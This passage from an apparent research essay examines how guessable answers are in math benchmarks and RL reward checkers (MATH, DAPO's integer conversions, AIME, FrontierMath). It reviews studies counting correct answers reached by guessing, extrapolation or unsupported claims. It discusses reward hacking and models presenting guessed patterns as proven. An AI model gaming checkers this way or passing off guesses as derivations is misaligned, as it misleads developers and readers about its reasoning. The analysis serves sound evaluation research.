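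The 55.95% also depends heavily on the 0.5% threshold. Integers between −100 and 100 make up almost a quarter of the set and barely qualify. The chance of guessing one is 1/201, slightly below the threshold, or 1/180, slightly above it, if the 21 small integers that have their own category are left out. Without the −100 to 100 category, the bounded share would be 33%.

Always answering "2" scores 2.69%, which is better than random guessing and the highest expected score for any strategy that ignores the question. If a model gives answer i with probability qᵢ, and that answer is right for a share sᵢ of the problems, the model's expected score is the sum of qᵢsᵢ. This is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest one, which is the 2.69% for "2".

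Wang and colleagues report 20.6% as the score for picking at random from the ten most common answers, but that is the share of problems whose answer is among the ten. A single random pick would score a tenth of that, or 2.06%, which is worse than always answering "2".

The 20.6% matters when a model gets several attempts, as in GRPO. If 16 responses each pick from the ten answers at random, at least one will be right on about 17% of the problems, compared with 99% for four-option questions. Blind guessing would therefore produce far fewer misleading updates on MATH than on four-option questions, but not a negligible number.

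A model can do better by reading just enough of the question to see that the answer must be a small integer. About 199 of the 1,806 problems with such answers have the answer 2, so always answering "2" on them is right 11% of the time, about as often as a random guess among nine options.

The bounded share falls from 69.2% at MATH's easiest level to 45.9% at its hardest. Wang and colleagues consider the high share among easy problems a particular risk early in training, when a model mostly solves those. But guessing matters least on problems the model can usually solve, so the 45.9% at the hardest level is more worrying.

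According to the paper's appendix, the effect on MATH is small compared with multiple choice. The experiments also didn't compare training on the bounded problems with training on the rest, which would have tested the claim directly.

### Turning answers into integers

Developers sometimes shorten answers on purpose. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, collected competition problems whose answers included expressions and formulas that a program can't easily compare. They had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer was an integer, which gave them about 17,000 problems with answers that are simple to check exactly. For example, if the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the rewritten problem is a + b + c.

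The paper's worked example asks for the smallest x that satisfies x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. The paper gives the original answer as 11 − 2√6. The rewritten question gives the answer's form as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19.

The original answer is wrong. The equation describes a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius √72, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. The new answer is still 19 because the three numbers have the same sum when 2 and 6 are swapped, so a model that made the same mistake would earn the reward.

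The checker can also reject a correct solution to the rewritten question. The question omits the condition that n has no square factors greater than 1, which mathematics contests usually include, so a model could leave the answer as 11 − √72 and get 11 + 1 + 72 = 84.

In another problem in *DAPO*, the solver must write the volume of a tetrahedron as k/m and then give k + m. The volume is 3/4, so the answer is 7. But 1/6, 2/5, 4/3, 5/2 and 6 also give 7 when written in lowest terms. The conversion turns a fraction into a small integer, which is the most guessable of the common answer forms in MATH, and a model that gets the fraction upside down still earns the reward.

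A different conversion would avoid some of these problems. For the circle, a developer could ask for the integer part of a million times x, which is 2,514,718. That answer is hard to guess, and it distinguishes 11 − 6√2 from 11 − 2√6. But it also tests arithmetic, so a model without a calculator might derive the right expression and still get no reward.

Integer answers are useful because checkers make many mistakes with other forms. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) describes seven kinds of error in commonly used rule-based checkers. When the reference answer is "5 or 13", some checkers read only one of the two values. When it is "3, 4, 5", some reject "5, 3, 4". The researchers limited their benchmark to problems with integer answers to avoid such cases. Integers don't prevent every error, though. If a model puts 20 in a box and then corrects it to 25, some checkers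 still read the 20.

Training on converted problems can work. *DAPO* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from near 0% to 50%, and when Wen and colleagues repeated the training, they found that sound reasoning also became more common. Conversion may still make training less effective, but nobody has compared training on converted problems with training on the same problems with their original answers. The closest evidence is the Principia experiment, in which training on numeric answers did almost as well as training on mathematical objects.

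### Answers designed to resist guessing

*DAPO* took the idea of integer answers from AIME, an American mathematics competition. As *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a small model, notes in describing the test, every AIME answer is an integer from 000 to 999. The table applies the earlier formula for the reasoned share of right answers to this range and to the shorter answers in MATH:

| Answer space and guessing strategy | Chance rate | Reasoned share, p_r = 0.1 | Reasoned share, p_r = 0.01 |
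|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10, always answering "2" | 11% | 50% | 8% |
| −10 to 10, random guess | 4.76% | 70% | 18% |
| All of MATH, random guess of the right form | 1.5% | 88% | 41% |
| −100 to 100, random guess | 0.5% | 96% | 67% |
| 0 to 999, random guess | 0.1% | 99% | 91% |

Open-ended sets can therefore differ greatly in how guessable they are. Hard problems with small-integer answers are vulnerable to blind guessing, while problems with AIME-style answers are fairly safe from it unless the model almost never solves them.

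Even a thousand possible answers may be too few to prevent lucky guesses when a model gets many attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for problems that small models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Over that many attempts, random guesses from 0 to 999 would be right at least once 64% of the time. Their selection therefore works like a much stricter version of Kimi k1.5's guess test, because it would exclude most problems with small answers.

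The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, requires much longer answers. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote problems for that tier, says that each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. This allowed the organisers to check answers without reading proofs. The answer to one public sample problem is an integer of about 70 digits. By the summer of 2026, the best models were solving about 90% of the tier, and blind guessing can't explain any of those solutions.

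However, a long answer can be easier to guess than it looks. The 70-digit number comes from combining two primes and a polynomial and then raising the result to a power. A model that guessed the primes, polynomial and exponent correctly could calculate every digit. The difficulty of guessing the answer therefore depends on how many plausible combinations of these there are, rather than on how many numbers have 70 digits.

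Requiring a long answer also excludes many good problems, because many natural mathematical questions ask for a dimension, a rank or a small count. Making the answer longer can mean asking a less natural question. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, asked 49 mathematicians for research-level questions with "unguessable" answers, meaning that someone who made several guesses without working out any details would have no realistic chance of being right. The organisers acknowledge that several of the final 100 questions had very few possible answers and were easy to guess.

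Repeated attempts also make lucky guesses more likely. In one stage, each model tried every question 20 times, and Stump and colleagues counted a question as solved if at least one attempt was right. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions, but it answered 19 of them correctly in three or fewer of the 20 attempts. Some of those could be lucky guesses, since guessing at random among 20 possible answers would succeed at least once in 20 attempts 64% of the time. They could equally be hard questions that the model only occasionally solves.

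### Guesses that use the problem

A large answer space makes blind guesses unlikely to succeed, but a model can still guess from partial work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls guess-resistant answers only a partial defence, because checking the answer doesn't show whether the model reached it for the right reasons.

A model can work out a few small cases and extrapolate. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) describes a problem about the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model stated that the maximum for 2m points is 2m² − 2m + 2, checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519 to get 537,686. No one would guess that number blindly, but the model reached it without showing that the pattern continues.

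A model can also propose a candidate and test it against the conditions. In a chemistry problem from the same study, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched, and stopped without checking any other salt. A third kind of informed guess is to assume a symmetry that the problem doesn't state, as the untrained model in Wen and colleagues' AIME example did when it treated a rhombus as a square.

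Informed guesses succeed far more often than blind ones, and their success depends more on the problem than on the length of the answer. Two studies from 2026 estimate how many correct answers lack a valid argument, and their results differ widely.

### Counting right answers without a valid argument

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They called a solution a hack if it replaced a step that the problem was meant to test with guessing, search or an unsupported claim. Three language models judged the solutions by majority vote, without seeing the reference answers. If one of the three had produced the solution, only the other two judged it, and they had to agree.

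The share of right answers flagged as hacks ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 figure rests on few cases because the model got only about a tenth of the problems right. For the three strongest models in a later experiment, the share was about 21% in mathematics and 5% in physics.

Ren and colleagues tested the judges on 300 solutions labelled by experts with doctorates. The judges agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, missing 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 17% of the sound solutions. The researchers therefore describe their hack rates as lower bounds. But with these error rates, missed hacks outnumber false flags only if more than about 30% of solutions are hacks, so the lower reported rates could be too high.

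The definition also covers more than lucky guesses. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, searched nearby for primes, and found six with the right product. The researchers count this as a hack because the model searched instead of using the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer is right.

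In a narrower test, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*) had three leading models write numbered-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They left out multiple-choice questions to reduce guessing. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

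Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, or 16%. Most of these errors didn't matter to the argument:

- In eight solutions, the model corrected the error or made it in an approach that it later abandoned.
- In seven, the error concerned a side claim.
- In seven, a numerical or algebraic error didn't change the requested result.
- In two, the model had no valid argument for its answer.

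So only two of the right answers (1.3%) were lucky in the relevant sense, and both questions had small answer spaces. One asked, in part, whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down. The model correctly chose "down", but for a reason that applied to the amplitude instead. The other asked how many eigenvalues (characteristic values of an equation) lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that a symmetry made two of them identical, but its count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

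The two studies disagree partly because they treat missing steps differently. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because the model hadn't justified it, so they would pass a correct formula stated without derivation, even if the model had guessed it. Ren and colleagues would flag that formula if the problem was meant to test the derivation, so they could flag a fact that the model reliably knows. The true rate of lucky answers probably lies between the two studies' estimates and varies with the subject.

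The form of the answer may also matter. Ren and colleagues found that hack rates ranged from 16% on a physics benchmark with symbolic answers to 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that integers are easier to search for and check than formulas, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

### From finished models to training

Both studies examined finished models, so any conclusion about training is an inference. Ren and colleagues conjecture that verifiable rewards encourage informed guessing, because a guess that passes a quick check earns more reward than giving up.

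Under GRPO, removing a problem's answer options stops blind guesses from earning rewards but increases the relative reward for informed guesses. Suppose that on an open-ended problem, 10% of responses derive the answer, 30% extrapolate from small cases and are right 60% of the time, and the rest fail. The mean reward is 0.28, so extrapolated answers average 0.32 above the mean, before dividing by the standard deviation. If the problem had four options and the failing responses guessed blindly, the mean would be 0.43, and extrapolated answers would average only 0.17 above it.

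Whether guessing from a pattern is harmful depends on what the developer wants. Mathematicians often guess a result before proving it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recounts that in the 1790s Gauss used tables of primes to guess that the number of primes up to x is roughly x/log x, which wasn't proved until 1896. A model that extrapolates well has likewise learned something useful. But if it presents the pattern as established, a reader can't rely on its reasoning.

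Changes between model versions don't clearly support the conjecture. Ren and colleagues found that the share of hacked solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. These models differ in much more than their use of verifiable rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.
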